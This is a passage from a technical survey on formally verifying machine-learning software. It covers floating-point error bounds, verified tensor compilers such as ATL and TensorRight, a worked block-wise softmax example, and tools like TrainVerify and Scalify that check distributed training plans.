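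These bounds also assume that no total overflows. Kellison and colleagues give a limit on the size of the entries that guarantees this. For a million terms in 64-bit arithmetic, the limit is above 10¹⁵⁰. Applying their formula to 4,096 terms in float16, whose largest number is 65,504, gives a limit of only about 1.47, partly because the formula allows for the worst possible rounding.

To connect the theorems to real code, they verified a C program that multiplies a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector. According to Rocq Prover's *package rocq-laproof*, the library now also covers C programs for dense matrices. The GPU kernels that train large models would need similar proofs.

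### Random errors and stochastic rounding

The bound nu/(1 − nu) covers the case where every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, they would partly cancel, and the typical total would grow like √n instead of n. For 4,096 terms, it would be about 64u (0.000004 in 32 bits and 0.25 in bfloat16) instead of 4,096u.

With ordinary rounding, however, the errors may not be independent. Once the bfloat16 total of ones gets stuck at 256, every further addition loses exactly 1 to rounding. A probabilistic bound that assumes independent errors would be wrong for this sum.

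Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with a higher probability for the nearer number, so that the average result is correct. When a program adds 0.003 to a weight of 1 in bfloat16, the result is 1.0078 with a probability of about 38% and 1 otherwise, so the average is 1.003. After a thousand such updates, the average weight across runs is 4, the exact sum, although any single run will differ.

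Chips have to approximate these probabilities with a limited number of random bits, and P3109 offers three ways to do so. Chang and colleagues prove that the fastest, using N random bits, has a bias of −2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾ times the gap between neighbouring numbers. They also prove that the other two can be unbiased, though one of them only for inputs of unlimited precision. Over n independent roundings, they show, the typical error of an unbiased method grows no faster than √n.

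A small rounding bias matters in a long training run. With 4 random bits, the bias is 1/32 of a gap, so n roundings shift the total by about n/32 gaps, while the typical random error is at most √n/2 gaps. The bias exceeds that bound after 256 roundings, and training updates each weight many thousands of times.

The theorem about √n does not apply directly to training. A rounding error in one step changes the weights, which changes the next gradient and so the next rounding. The probability of rounding up is still correct at each step, but the errors are no longer independent, and the network can amplify earlier ones.

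### From one operation to a whole run

To bound the error of a training step, a proof must combine the errors of all the step's operations. Each layer adds new rounding errors and passes on the errors in its input. If the absolute weights feeding each neuron add up to 10, a layer can multiply an incoming error by 10, and ten such layers can multiply it by 10¹⁰. Real errors rarely grow this much, but a worst-case proof must allow for it. This helps explain why the bound proved for Koonce's digit network is so far above the measured error.

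A training step also uses functions such as the exponential in softmax, for which the IEEE rule of rounding the exact result once doesn't reliably hold in practice. FloatLib has fast programs for these functions in binary formats, but no proof that they round correctly. It also has separate programs that return an interval proved to contain the exact exponential or logarithm. A bound for a real training step would need a similar guarantee for the chip's own functions.

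For a loop that repeats many times, the important question is whether old errors shrink or grow. Tekriwal, Appel and colleagues, in *Verified Correctness, Accuracy, and Convergence of a Stationary Iterative Linear Solver*, answer it for the Jacobi method, which solves systems of linear equations by repeated correction. Take the equations

4x + y = 9 and x + 3y = 5

whose solution is x = 2, y = 1. Jacobi's method solves the first equation for x and the second for y, using the previous values on the right:

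x′ = (9 − y)/4, y′ = (5 − x)/3

Starting from x = 0 and y = 0, the larger of the two errors is 2, then 0.67, 0.17 and 0.06. Each step multiplies the larger error by at most 1/3.

With rounding, the error eₖ after k steps satisfies

eₖ₊₁ ≤ ρeₖ + d

where ρ is the factor by which old errors shrink, with a small allowance for rounding, and d bounds the new error from one step. Applying this repeatedly gives

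eₖ ≤ ρᵏe₀ + d(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ)

If ρ = 1/3, the accumulated rounding error never exceeds 1.5d, however long the program runs.

Tekriwal and colleagues prove in Rocq that a C program using this method reaches a requested accuracy within a stated number of steps and never overflows. The theorem applies to matrices in which each diagonal entry is larger than the rest of its row combined, and which meet further conditions that a program can check quickly. For other matrices, they prove that the program detects any overflow and stops. The proof is about 16,000 lines long, for about 60 lines of C, and ruling out overflow took the most time.

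They expect the same kind of analysis to work for many other iterative methods, including nonlinear ones. For gradient descent, whether it works depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose rounding makes the weights in one run slightly different from those in another. With a single weight, a learning rate η and a curvature (second derivative) c, the difference changes by a factor of about 1 − ηc each step. If the curvature is positive everywhere and η is small enough, this factor lies between 0 and 1, and a bound like Jacobi's is possible. The bound may still be loose. If the factor is 0.999999, the bound is a million times d.

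The loss of a neural network is usually non-convex, so it also curves downward in some directions. In those directions, c is negative and the factor is greater than 1. With ρ = 1.01, the formula for eₖ gives an accumulated error of about 2 million times d after 1,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, the bound is d times a number with more than 40 digits.

No cleverer proof can always avoid this growth, because the runs themselves can separate. Consider the loss

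L(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4

which has minima at −1 and 1 and a peak between them at 0. Gradient descent that starts exactly at 0 stays there, because the slope is 0. If a rounding error moves the weight to 0.00000006, about one unit roundoff in 32 bits, a learning rate of 0.1 increases the distance from 0 by about 10% per step. After about 150 steps the weight is 0.1, and it then approaches 1. An equally small error in the other direction leads to −1. Any bound that covers both runs must allow their final weights to differ by 2, the full distance between the minima.

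Adam can amplify errors even faster. Its first step divides each gradient by the gradient's absolute value plus a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, so gradients of 0.000001 and −0.000001 move a weight by almost the full learning rate in opposite directions. If rounding flips the sign of such a small gradient, the weight moves that far in the wrong direction.

In the example with two minima, however, both runs reach a loss of 0, so a theorem about the final loss could hold even though no useful bound on the final weights exists.

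## Can the compilers that turn tensor programs into fast code be verified?

A tensor compiler turns a graph of tensor operations into code that runs fast on a particular chip. Moving numbers to and from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, so the compiler rearranges the program to move fewer of them. It may fuse two operations, such as by adding a bias and applying ReLU in the same loop, so that the intermediate tensor never goes to memory. It may reorder loops or tile them (split the work into blocks that fit in fast memory). It may also change a tensor's layout, such as by storing a matrix column by column instead of row by row.

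These changes should leave the result alone. Su, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *TorchProbe*, state the requirement for PyTorch's compiler. For every program P and every input x on which P gives a valid result,

compiled(P)(x) = P(x)

A result is valid if P finishes without errors and without producing infinities or "not a number". Su and colleagues used the equation to test the compiler by generating programs with awkward Python features and comparing the compiled and uncompiled versions. They found 20 previously unknown bugs, all confirmed by developers, in the compiler and in Triton, which it uses to produce GPU kernels. A proof has to cover every program and input, so researchers have looked for ways to divide the problem.

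### Optimizing a program with theorems

Liu, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Tensor-Program Optimization Via High-Level Scheduling Rewrites*, present ATL, a small tensor language inside the proof assistant Rocq. An ATL program is a mathematical expression. Write gen(i < n) e for the list of values that e takes as i runs from 0 to n − 1. The product of an N × K matrix A and a K × M matrix B is then

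gen(i < N) gen(j < M) Σₖ A[i, k] · B[k, j]

The user optimizes a program by applying rewrite rules one at a time. Each rule is a theorem about the language, and Rocq assembles the steps into a proof that the final program equals the original. Users can add new rules if they prove them first. Tiling a short pipeline that adds neighbouring values takes ten commands.

In simplified notation, the rule for tiling a list into blocks of 8 is

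gen(i < n) f[i] = truncₙ gen(b < ⌈n/8⌉) gen(c < 8) [8b + c < n] · f[8b + c]

The bracket is a guard, which equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The operator truncₙ lays the blocks end to end and keeps the first n entries. If n = 10, there are two blocks with 16 places in total. The guard fills the last six places with zeros, and truncₙ drops them.

The guard matters most after translation to C. In ATL's mathematics, reading past the end of a list returns zero, so the equation would hold without the guard. A C program would instead read whatever was in memory after f[9]. Liu and colleagues therefore need a separate check that the optimized program never reads out of bounds.

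Some rules have a further side condition called consistency (Liu, 2026, *A Verified Approach to High-Performance Tensor-Program Optimization*). A tensor is consistent if it is nonempty and all its entries have the same shape. The expression gen(i < n) gen(j < i) 1 is not consistent, because its rows have lengths 0, 1, 2 and so on. The user has to prove consistency only when a rule requires it, and Rocq can usually find the proof automatically.

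Tiling also showed that a compiler needs control over where results are stored, which ordinary functional languages don't provide. Suppose a program computes a 4 × 4 matrix product in 2 × 2 tiles. A direct translation into C has the right loops but stores the results in the order in which it computes them. The entry in row 0, column 2 then goes to position 4 of the output, which belongs to row 1, column 0, instead of position 2.

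ATL solves this with reshape operators such as trunc. In a proof, a reshape operator is an ordinary function defined in terms of gen and indexing, so theorems about it are relatively easy to prove. During translation, it changes where the generated loop writes.

The 2022 proofs covered the rewrites. *A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) then proved that the translation into C-like code is correct. This required adding a type system, because the earlier translation relied on unstated safety conditions. In the tiling example, for instance, the generated loops cover 16 positions but the output array has only 10, so the program must never write the six surplus entries. The types record which entries are padding, and the correctness theorem applies to every program that passes the type check.

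The C code from the 2022 system ran about as fast as Halide's on a small set of examples. Halide is a widely used image-processing language in which users also choose the optimizations, but its compiler has no correctness proof. Unlike Halide, ATL could also express im2col, a way of turning a convolution into a matrix multiplication. *A Mechanized Algebra of Verified Data Structures for Optimizing Sparse Tensor Programs* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) extends ATL to tensors that are mostly zeros.

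This is the most complete chain of proofs for a tensor compiler discussed here, but verifying training code would take more. The examples are single computations, such as blurring an image or multiplying matrices, and in the 2022 system the C compiler decided how to use vector instructions and multiple threads. ATL also uses exact real numbers, while the C code uses floats.

### Proving the rules of an existing compiler

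Few engineers will rewrite their models in ATL, but many already use Google's XLA compiler. Its algebraic simplifier applies rewrite rules to nearly every program. Arora and colleagues built TensorRight to prove these rules correct automatically. A user writes both sides of a rule and any precondition, and an SMT solver searches for a case in which the sides differ.

One rule merges two paddings. If pad(Y, p) inserts p zeros at the start of each axis, with a separate number for each axis, then

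pad(pad(Y, p), q) = pad(Y, p + q), provided p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0

The precondition is needed because negative padding removes entries. Padding the list (7, 8) by −1 and then by 1 gives (0, 8), while padding it once by their sum, 0, leaves (7, 8).

To cover tensors of every size, TensorRight represents Y in the solver as an unknown function from positions to values, and the sizes and paddings as unknown whole numbers. It handles the number of axes with the rank bound mentioned earlier, and the padding rule shows where that bound comes from.

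In this rule, the value at position a depends on whether a ≥ q on every axis and whether a ≥ p + q on every axis. Suppose the two sides of the rule differ somewhere in a tensor with three axes. They will still differ after we delete an axis if the deletion doesn't change whether either condition holds. A condition that holds on every axis still holds after the deletion, and one that fails on two or more axes still fails. We have to keep an axis only if it is the only one on which a condition fails. With two conditions, we have to keep at most two axes, so we can delete the third. By repeating this argument, we can reduce a counterexample of any higher rank to one with two axes. If the solver finds no counterexample at ranks 1 and 2, the rule holds at every rank.

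A rule may also read the same tensor at several positions. Deleting an axis must not merge two of these positions, because a single entry cannot have two values, so each pair of positions can protect one more axis. For a rule with m conditions that reads one tensor at r positions, it is enough to check ranks up to

m + r(r − 1)/2

or rank 1 if this is zero. The earlier rule that held for lists but failed for tables has one condition and reads Y at two positions, so the formula gives 2, the rank at which it fails. Operations such as matrix multiplication treat some axes differently from others. TensorRight therefore groups the axes by role and computes a bound for each group.

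The simplifier has 175 rules. Arora and colleagues could express 121 of them and proved 115.

| Kind of rule | In XLA | Expressed | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic on entries | 56 | 46 | 45 |
| Exponentials, powers and similar functions | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums, matrix products and convolutions | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| Reshape and bitcast | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Others, such as slicing and padding | 58 | 54 | 52 |
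| Total | 175 | 121 | 115 |

Most of the proofs (108) took less than a second, and the slowest took about 23 seconds. Two earlier automatic systems, TASO and PET, could express only 14 and 18 of the rules, respectively, and checked those for limited ranks or sizes.

More than half of the 54 rules TensorRight could not express involve reshape or bitcast, which depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory. Reshaping a 2 × 3 table into a 3 × 2 table sends entry (i, j) to position 3i + j. This position combines the two axes, so the argument about deleting axes one at a time no longer works. Most of the remaining gaps come from operators the researchers had not implemented or that solvers handle badly, such as logarithms. Of the six rules they could express but not prove, three had proof attempts that ran out of time, and three needed facts about sums that the tool lacked.

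The 115 proofs were not all fully automatic. To show that two sums are equal, TensorRight needs a hint from the user about which terms in one match which terms in the other. Such hints were enough for 13 of the 17 proved rules in the third row, but the user had to finish part of the argument for the other four. The proofs also cover only the rules as people wrote them in TensorRight's language. XLA applies its rules through C++ code, and a mistake there could still produce a wrong program.

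Proofs can also help a compiler produce faster code. One XLA rule absorbs padding into a convolution, but only if the padding adds no zeros between entries. In a code comment, XLA's developers say they "cowardly refuse to think about" the general case. There, the convolution may already spread its input so that entries lie d places apart. If the padding first puts s zeros between neighbouring entries, they end up d(s + 1) places apart, and t zeros at the start take up dt places. Arora and colleagues worked out a general rule along these lines, and TensorRight proved it. XLA could therefore apply the optimization in cases it now skips.

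### Checking one compilation at a time

Translation validation compares the input and output of a single compilation, so it does not require a proof of each rule. Tensor shapes are usually known when the program is compiled, so it does not require a theorem about every rank either.

*SMT-Based Translation Validation for Machine Learning Compiler* (Bang et al., 2022) applies this method to MLIR, a framework on which many machine learning compilers are built. Solvers are too slow at reasoning about exact floating-point arithmetic on large tensors, so the validator starts with a looser description. For instance, it might represent addition as an unknown function f, constrained only by f(a, b) = f(b, a). If two graphs give the same results for every such f, they also do so for floating-point addition. If their results differ for some f, the mismatch may be a false alarm, because that f may not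 behave like addition. The validator then adds detail and tries again.

This method can prove that floating-point results are identical, without assuming exact real numbers. It accepts a compilation that moves a + b to another loop, but not one that replaces (a + b) + c with a + (b + c), since the two can round differently. Bang and colleagues validated high-level transformations of three small networks, after splitting them into pieces, and found places where MLIR's behaviour did not match its specification.

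*Tenspiler* (Qiu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) translates ordinary C++ or Python loops into tensor code by searching for an equivalent tensor expression. Because a loop may run any number of times, the tool also has to find a loop invariant, such as "after r rows, the output equals the expression applied to the first r rows". If a solver confirms the invariant and the final result, the tool outputs the expression as code for one of six targets, including PyTorch and NumPy. Across the paper's benchmarks, the translated computations ran 105 times as fast on average as the original sequential code.

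The solver does not check the printing step, so a correct tensor expression can be printed as NumPy code whose operations behave slightly differently. One of their examples blends two images by computing a + b − ab/255 for each pair of pixels, and the NumPy version is `b + a - b * a // 255`. If both images are stored as 8-bit arrays, NumPy keeps the product in 8 bits too, and 100 × 100 wraps around to 16. Blending two pixels of value 100 then gives 200 in NumPy, but 161 in the C++ function, which uses wider integers for the product.

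### GPU kernels and block-wise softmax

A GPU kernel divides its work among thousands of threads. Proving the kernel correct requires showing that each thread uses the right addresses, that no thread reads a value before another has written it, and that the arithmetic computes the intended function.

Liu's thesis formalizes CuTe, NVIDIA's notation for tensor layouts, which map the indices of each entry to a memory address. CuTe describes a layout by a length and a stride for each axis. For a 4 × 8 matrix, strides of 8 and 1 put entry (i, j) at address 8i + j, so the matrix is stored row by row. Strides of 1 and 4 put it at i + 4j, so the matrix is stored column by column. Kernels combine such layouts to assign parts of a matrix to tiles and threads, and Liu proves properties of some of the operations they use to do this.

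One layout operation merges two axes into one. Consider axes of lengths 4 and 8, with the first index changing fastest. With strides of 1 and 4, the addresses run from 0 to 31 in order, so a single axis of length 32 and stride 1 describes the same layout. With strides of 8 and 1, the addresses are 0, 8, 16, 24, 1 and so on, and no single stride fits. The merge is correct only if the second stride equals the first length times the first stride. Theorems about layouts can rule out mistakes of this kind, but they don't show that threads wait for one another when they should.

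The arithmetic of a kernel can also differ greatly from the formula it implements. Attention, the operation through which a language model combines information from different positions in a text, takes scores x₁, …, xₙ and values v₁, …, vₙ and computes

Σ exp(xᵢ) vᵢ / Σ exp(xᵢ)

This is an average of the values, weighted by softmax. Programs usually subtract the largest score, m, from every score before exponentiating. This multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(−m), which leaves the result unchanged but keeps every exponential at or below 1, so none can overflow.

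The ordinary method has to see every score before it knows m. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, avoids storing all the scores by processing them in blocks. It keeps the largest score so far, m, and two totals:

ℓ = Σ exp(xᵢ − m) and a = Σ exp(xᵢ − m) vᵢ

If a new block raises the maximum from m to m′, the kernel multiplies both totals by exp(m − m′). Since

exp(xᵢ − m) · exp(m − m′) = exp(xᵢ − m′)

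the totals are now what they would have been if the kernel had used m′ from the start. The kernel then adds the terms of the new block. By induction over the blocks, a/ℓ ends up equal to the attention formula.

For example, take the scores 0, ln 3 and ln 6, with values 10, 20 and 30. The exponentials are 1, 3 and 6, so the softmax weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the ordinary result is 1 + 6 + 18 = 25. Suppose the first two scores form one block and the third forms another.

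| Step | m | ℓ | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 0 and ln 3 | ln 3 | 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 | 10/3 + 20 = 70/3 |
| Multiply by exp(ln 3 − ln 6) = 1/2 | ln 6 | 2/3 | 35/3 |
| Add the term for ln 6 | ln 6 | 2/3 + 1 = 5/3 | 35/3 + 30 = 125/3 |

The result is (125/3)/(5/3) = 25, as before.

If a programmer forgot the multiplication, the totals would be 7/3 and 160/3, and the result would be about 22.9. But if the block containing ln 6 came first, the maximum would never rise, so the missing factor would be 1 and the result would still be 25. A test catches this bug only if a later block contains a new maximum. A proof attempt would fail at the induction step whatever the order of the blocks.

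### When a correct rewrite changes the answer

The proof of block-wise softmax uses the rule that exp(x) exp(y) = exp(x + y), which holds only approximately in rounded arithmetic. Suppose a computer rounds the exponentials and every later result to three significant digits, with ties going to the even digit. In the example, the ordinary method, which subtracts ln 6 from the start, gives 41.7/1.67, or 25.0. The block-wise method gives 41.6/1.66, or 25.1. Both programs are correct over the reals, and the results differ only because of rounding.

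Sometimes the difference is much larger. A proof over the reals would let a compiler remove the subtraction of m, since it cancels. The softmax weights for two scores of 100 should both be 1/2, but without the subtraction, a 32-bit program overflows and returns "not a number", as in the softplus example. TensorRight's rules for sums likewise treat v · Σxᵢ and Σ(v · xᵢ) as equal. In float16, adding 40,000 to itself and then halving the result gives infinity, while halving each term before adding gives 40,000.

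This serious gap affects some proofs more than others. A rule that only moves entries around, like the one for padding, holds whatever the entries are, including floats. Tiling the rows and columns of a matrix product is also harmless, because each entry of the result is still the sum of the same products, added in the same order. Splitting the sum inside each entry changes that order and therefore the rounding.

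One way to close the gap is to account for rounding in the theorem. Tekriwal and Sarracino do this for a compiler that computes ab + c with a fused multiply-add instead of a separate multiplication and addition. They work with a formal model of LLVM, a compiler framework used for many programming languages. Under their theorem, if both versions start with the same variables and every result is finite, the final results differ by at most a stated bound that depends on the sizes of a, b and c. The two versions store different intermediate values, so the theorem also has to specify which variables should match.

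Their result covers one expression in 64-bit arithmetic. They extracted the two pieces of code and matched the variables by hand. The LLVM model cannot yet track errors from one instruction to the next, and for a whole network, the bounds could also become too loose to be useful.

Another option is to forbid any rewrite that can change a rounded result. The correctness theorem is then bit-for-bit equality, so no errors accumulate. This rules out "fast math", the compiler options that relax the rules of IEEE arithmetic, and unrequested changes of precision like the one behind Anthropic's vanishing tokens. The compiled code would be slower, because the compiler could not turn ordinary attention into FlashAttention or split a long sum among threads. Engineers could recover some of the speed by writing the block-wise formula or a fixed order of summation into the source program. The compiler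 would then have to preserve that order, and a separate proof could connect the new source to the original formula.

Most developers instead rely on tolerance tests, which run on the real chip but can miss small errors. Proving a rewrite correct over the reals makes these tests more informative, because a discrepancy too large to be rounding error must then come from something outside the proof, such as the code that applies the rewrite, the generated kernel or the chip.

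## Can training spread over many chips be shown equal to training on one?

Large models train on many chips because one chip cannot hold all the parameters or process the data quickly enough. Engineers combine three main ways of dividing the work. Data parallelism gives every chip a copy of the model and part of the batch, then combines the chips' gradients. Tensor parallelism splits a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, among several chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip different layers and passes small pieces of the batch, called microbatches, from one chip to the next. One plan that Lu and colleagues verified, for the language model Llama 3 405B, uses 64 copies of the model, each with 16 pipeline stages of 8 chips, for a total of 8,192 chips.

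Tensor parallelism can split a neuron's computation, y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, by putting each product on its own chip. If the products are 3 and −2, neither chip has the answer, 1, until an all-reduce adds the chips' values and gives every chip the total. If the program omits the all-reduce, one chip continues with 3 and the other with −2. A program can also split a tensor in the wrong place or multiply a result by the wrong factor. Lu and colleagues found 79 bugs specific to parallel training in the records of three training frameworks (Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler). Of these, 53 involved a wrongly transformed operation and 26 involved communication, with some counted under both.

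### The average of two averages

Wrong factors are easy to introduce when chips hold different amounts of data, as in the earlier example of two chips with 10 and 30 tokens. If their mean losses are 3 and 1, the total loss is 10 × 3 + 30 × 1 = 60, so the true mean is 60/40 = 1.5. Averaging the two means would incorrectly give 2.

If a and b are the total losses on the two chips, the faulty program computes ½(a/10 + b/30), while the specification requires (a + b)/40. These are equal only if b = 3a, when both chips have the same mean loss. A solver would quickly find a counterexample, such as a = b = 30. A test with 20 tokens on each chip would miss the error, because the two formulas then agree for every a and b. The correct program divides each chip's total by 40 before adding, so the chips must first share their token counts.

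The same mistake can occur on a single chip. To save memory, a program may process the microbatches one after another and add up their gradients before updating the weights, which is called gradient accumulation. If it averages the mean losses of the microbatches, tokens in the shorter ones count too much. An equivalence check detects this only if the single-device specification doesn't contain the same mistake.

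Lu and colleagues analyse a related bug in Megatron-LM, which appeared when several chips shared one long text. Megatron-LM normally multiplied the loss by the number of these chips, C, because a later step divided the gradients by a number that included C. An optional setting made the later step divide by the total number of tokens instead, but the multiplication by C remained, so the gradients were C times too large. With C = 2, a true mean loss of 1.5 would have become 3.

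Users and developers took ten days to reproduce this bug and find its cause. The Adam optimizer can make such errors harder to notice, because a constant factor mostly cancels when Adam rescales the gradients. Taking an average of averages does more lasting damage, because it usually changes the gradient's direction as well as its length.

### How TrainVerify compares two plans

TrainVerify, a tool by Lu and colleagues, starts from two computation graphs of one training step. The single-device graph is the specification, and the other represents the distributed plan. PyTorch's tracing tools usually record only the forward pass, so TrainVerify adds the backward pass, the optimizer's update and measurements such as the overall size of the gradient.

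To compare the graphs, TrainVerify needs a record of which pieces of the distributed plan correspond to each tensor in the original. Lu and colleagues call this record the tensor's lineage. It shows which slice of the tensor each chip holds, and whether its values are final or must still be added to those on other chips. In the neuron example, the lineage of the input is x = (x₁, x₂). The lineage of the output is y = y₁ + y₂ before the all-reduce, and afterwards each chip should hold y itself.

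TrainVerify then executes both graphs symbolically, replacing every tensor entry with an unknown real number and carrying out the operations as algebra. After the all-reduce, each chip holds the expression x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, as the specification requires. Without the all-reduce, the first chip would hold only x₁w₁, and the SMT solver could return x₂ = w₂ = 1 as a counterexample. TrainVerify first tries to simplify both expressions to the same form, which is much faster, and calls the solver only if that fails.

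The expression for a network with 126 layers would be far too long for this, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into stages at the tensors that have a lineage. For each stage, it checks that if the inputs correspond, the outputs do too. It can check the stages in parallel because each check assumes the results that earlier stages must establish. The reasoning isn't circular because the graph has no cycles. The inputs to the first stage correspond by definition, so its outputs correspond, and these are the inputs to later stages. If any stage fails, the whole verification fails.

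Cutting the graphs makes the check stricter than the equation g(x) = f(x), because the tensors must correspond at every cut. A plan that doubled a value in one stage and halved it in the next would compute the right result but fail the check. Megatron-LM deliberately does something similar when it multiplies the loss by C and corrects the gradients later, so for that bug Lu and colleagues compare the final gradients instead of the losses.

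### Checking small tensors instead of large ones

Even a single stage can contain millions of numbers, but most operations repeat the same calculation at many positions. Every entry of a matrix product, for example, is a row of one matrix times a column of another. TrainVerify therefore shrinks the tensors and checks the small version. An axis shared by two tensors must shrink by the same amount in both. An axis that the program sums over must keep at least two entries, because the sum, product and maximum of a single entry are all that entry.

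The argument that nothing is lost has two parts. The first concerns operations such as sums, which combine the entries of a list two at a time and give the same result in any order. If two such operations agree on every pair of numbers, they therefore agree on longer lists too.

In most layers, the program computes every output entry with the same formula, and the positions of the inputs it reads depend linearly on the position of the output. If two graphs share the formula and the rule for input positions, they agree at every position in a tensor of any size. The check on small tensors has to show that the two graphs share the rule for input positions.

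Agreement at a single output position is not always enough, although Lu and colleagues state a theorem in their preprint that it is. For example, a matrix and its transpose always agree in the top-left entry but generally differ elsewhere. For two linear rules that each read one entry of a matrix, agreement at positions (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) is enough, because a linear rule is fixed by its values at these three positions. The small tensors must therefore be large enough to tell different rules apart. TrainVerify can shrink an axis to length 1 unless an operation's constraints forbid it, and people write those constraints by hand.

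Some operations need special treatment because they do not repeat the same calculation everywhere. A causal mask, which hides later positions in a text, needs at least two positions to have any effect. An embedding layer uses a token's number to look up a row in a table. The solver cannot handle a lookup when that number is unknown, so TrainVerify gives the tokens distinct, known numbers and leaves the contents of the rows unknown.

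### What TrainVerify verified and what it caught

The largest plans were for Llama 3 405B on 8,192 chips and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048. In the June 2025 preprint, verifying them took 47 and 31 hours respectively on one machine with 48 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. The version Lu and colleagues published in October reduces this to at most half a day. That version chooses the smallest tensor sizes separately for each stage instead of once for the whole model, which may explain part of the improvement. Even 47 hours is short compared with a training run of several weeks.

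Lu and colleagues tested TrainVerify by recreating 14 real bugs in plans for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It detected all 14, each within a minute. They chose the bugs from the kinds of error TrainVerify is designed to find, so the result doesn't show what share of all parallel training bugs it would catch. TrainVerify does not cover errors in how a program manages stored values, such as updating the bfloat16 copy of the weights but not the 32-bit copy.

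TrainVerify also found two new kinds of faulty plan in nnScaler, the framework that produced the plans. In the first kind, nnScaler split a text among chips but did not split the table that encodes each token's position. If two chips share a text of eight tokens, the second chip gives tokens 5 to 8 the positions of tokens 1 to 4. In the second, the backward pass used tensors that no operation had produced. This fault did not affect the generated program, because PyTorch's gradient accumulation happened to avoid it.

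### Rewriting one graph into the other

Equality saturation is a faster way to compare graphs. It uses an e-graph, a data structure that groups equal expressions into classes. A program applies rewrite rules repeatedly, adding each new expression without deleting the old one, and merges two classes whenever a rule shows they are equal. It stops when the rules produce nothing new. If the outputs of both graphs are then in the same class, the graphs are equivalent.

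For the neuron, one rule is enough:

(x₁, x₂) · (w₁, w₂) = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂

This puts the single-device product and the distributed sum in the same class. If both programs apply ReLU next, those results also merge, because the same operation on equal inputs gives equal outputs. A faulty program that applied ReLU before adding would turn products of 3 and −2 into 3 + 0 = 3 instead of ReLU(1) = 1, and no correct rule could merge the two results.

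Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues apply this method in a tool called Scalify (*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, 2025). Scalify tracks which expressions are equal and how each distributed tensor relates to the original. The chips may hold slices of the original, parts that add up to it, or complete copies. Under Scalify's rules, for example, multiplying two matrices split along the summed axis gives parts of a sum, and an all-reduce turns these parts into complete copies. The rules apply to whole tensors of any size, so Scalify does not have to shrink them. It also reuses its result for a layer wherever that layer repeats.

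Scalify verified Llama-3.1-405B in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a 6-core machine with 16 GB of memory. Zulkifli and colleagues compare this with the days that TrainVerify took in its preprint, but the tasks differ because Scalify's graphs cover only inference (running a finished model) on 32 processor cores of Amazon's Trainium chips, with no backward pass or optimizer. They expect the method to work for training too, but their software currently exports only inference graphs, and Scalify does not yet support pipeline parallelism.

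The speed also depends on 25 general rules that the researchers wrote by hand. If the rules are correct, every graph that Scalify accepts is correct, but one false rule could cause Scalify to accept a faulty graph. Scalify may also reject a correct graph because it lacks a suitable rule.

In a test on 19 recreated known bugs, Scalify detected 17 and missed two that arose outside the stage in which the framework builds the graph. It also found five previously unknown bugs in two Amazon frameworks. In one of these bugs, operations used inconsistent precision. TrainVerify could not detect that kind of error, because it treats every number as an exact real.

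One of the known bugs concerned the order of data in memory. Suppose a program stores two texts, a and b, one token position at a time:

a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃, b₃

To recover the two texts from the entries a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃, b₃, the program should arrange them in three rows of two and then transpose the table. The faulty program arranged them directly in two rows of three, which gives (a₁, b₁, a₂) and (b₂, a₃, b₃). This table has the right shape, but each row mixes the two texts. Scalify catches the error by tracking each axis through the program under its own name. It then reports operations whose inputs match the original but whose outputs do not, along with the line of source code.

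Entangle and Aerify also use e-graphs to check distributed models, according to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*. Entangle's developers wrote its rules by hand. One rule is that applying GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, to two joined tensors gives the same result as applying it to each and then joining the results.

Emerge, the same paper's checker, generates its own rules. It compares two inference programs for the same model, one from the Hugging Face Transformers library and one from vLLM, which is built for speed. Emerge runs both on the same input and looks for pairs of tensors with nearly equal values. For each pair, it proposes a rule that would make them equal and tries to prove the rule with an SMT solver.

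A rule can hold for one tensor size and fail for another. Suppose a program can cut a list into pieces of length 512 or into three equal pieces. With 1,536 entries, both methods give three pieces of 512. With 1,200, the first gives pieces of 512, 512 and 176, while the second gives three pieces of 400. Emerge adds the required size as a condition and proves the rule under it.

Across five models, Emerge proved 64 of the 86 rules it used and only tested the other 22 on random inputs. The tested rules mostly concern attention and other fused kernels. All five models use attention, so the claim that two complete programs are equivalent depends partly on tests.

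| | TrainVerify | Scalify | Emerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs compared | Distributed and single-device training steps | Distributed and single-device inference | Two inference programs for the same model |
| Basis for equality | Solver, on reduced tensors | Hand-written rules | Generated rules, some only tested |
| Time | Up to half a day for the largest models | 2 min 37 s for Llama-3.1-405B | 5 min 50 s for Mistral 12B |
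| Known bugs detected | 14 of 14 | 17 of 19 | 10 of 13 |

### From the plan to the running program

TrainVerify's guarantee applies to the plan, which it reads from nnScaler's internal graph. It does not check the program that nnScaler then generates from the plan for each chip. The single-device graph also comes from nnScaler, and Lu and colleagues assume it is correct.

They also had to reconstruct parts of the training step that the internal graph leaves out. The code that measures the size of the gradient is separate, so they added an equivalent calculation by hand. The preprint represents the optimizer as a single update on each chip, without its internal details, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake inside Adam.

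Megatron-LM is harder to check because its developers write the division of work directly into the code, and it does not produce the graph and lineage that TrainVerify needs. Checking it would require extracting a graph from its code and supplying the lineage. To reproduce Megatron-LM's bugs, Lu and colleagues instead introduced equivalent errors into nnScaler or its plans.

The proof also assumes that the communication library's all-reduce returns the correct sum, that each kernel computes its operation, and that the data loader gives each chip the right part of the batch. If the loader sent the same examples to two chips, the program would carry out the verified plan on the wrong data. Rounding can also make the distributed run differ from a single-device run.

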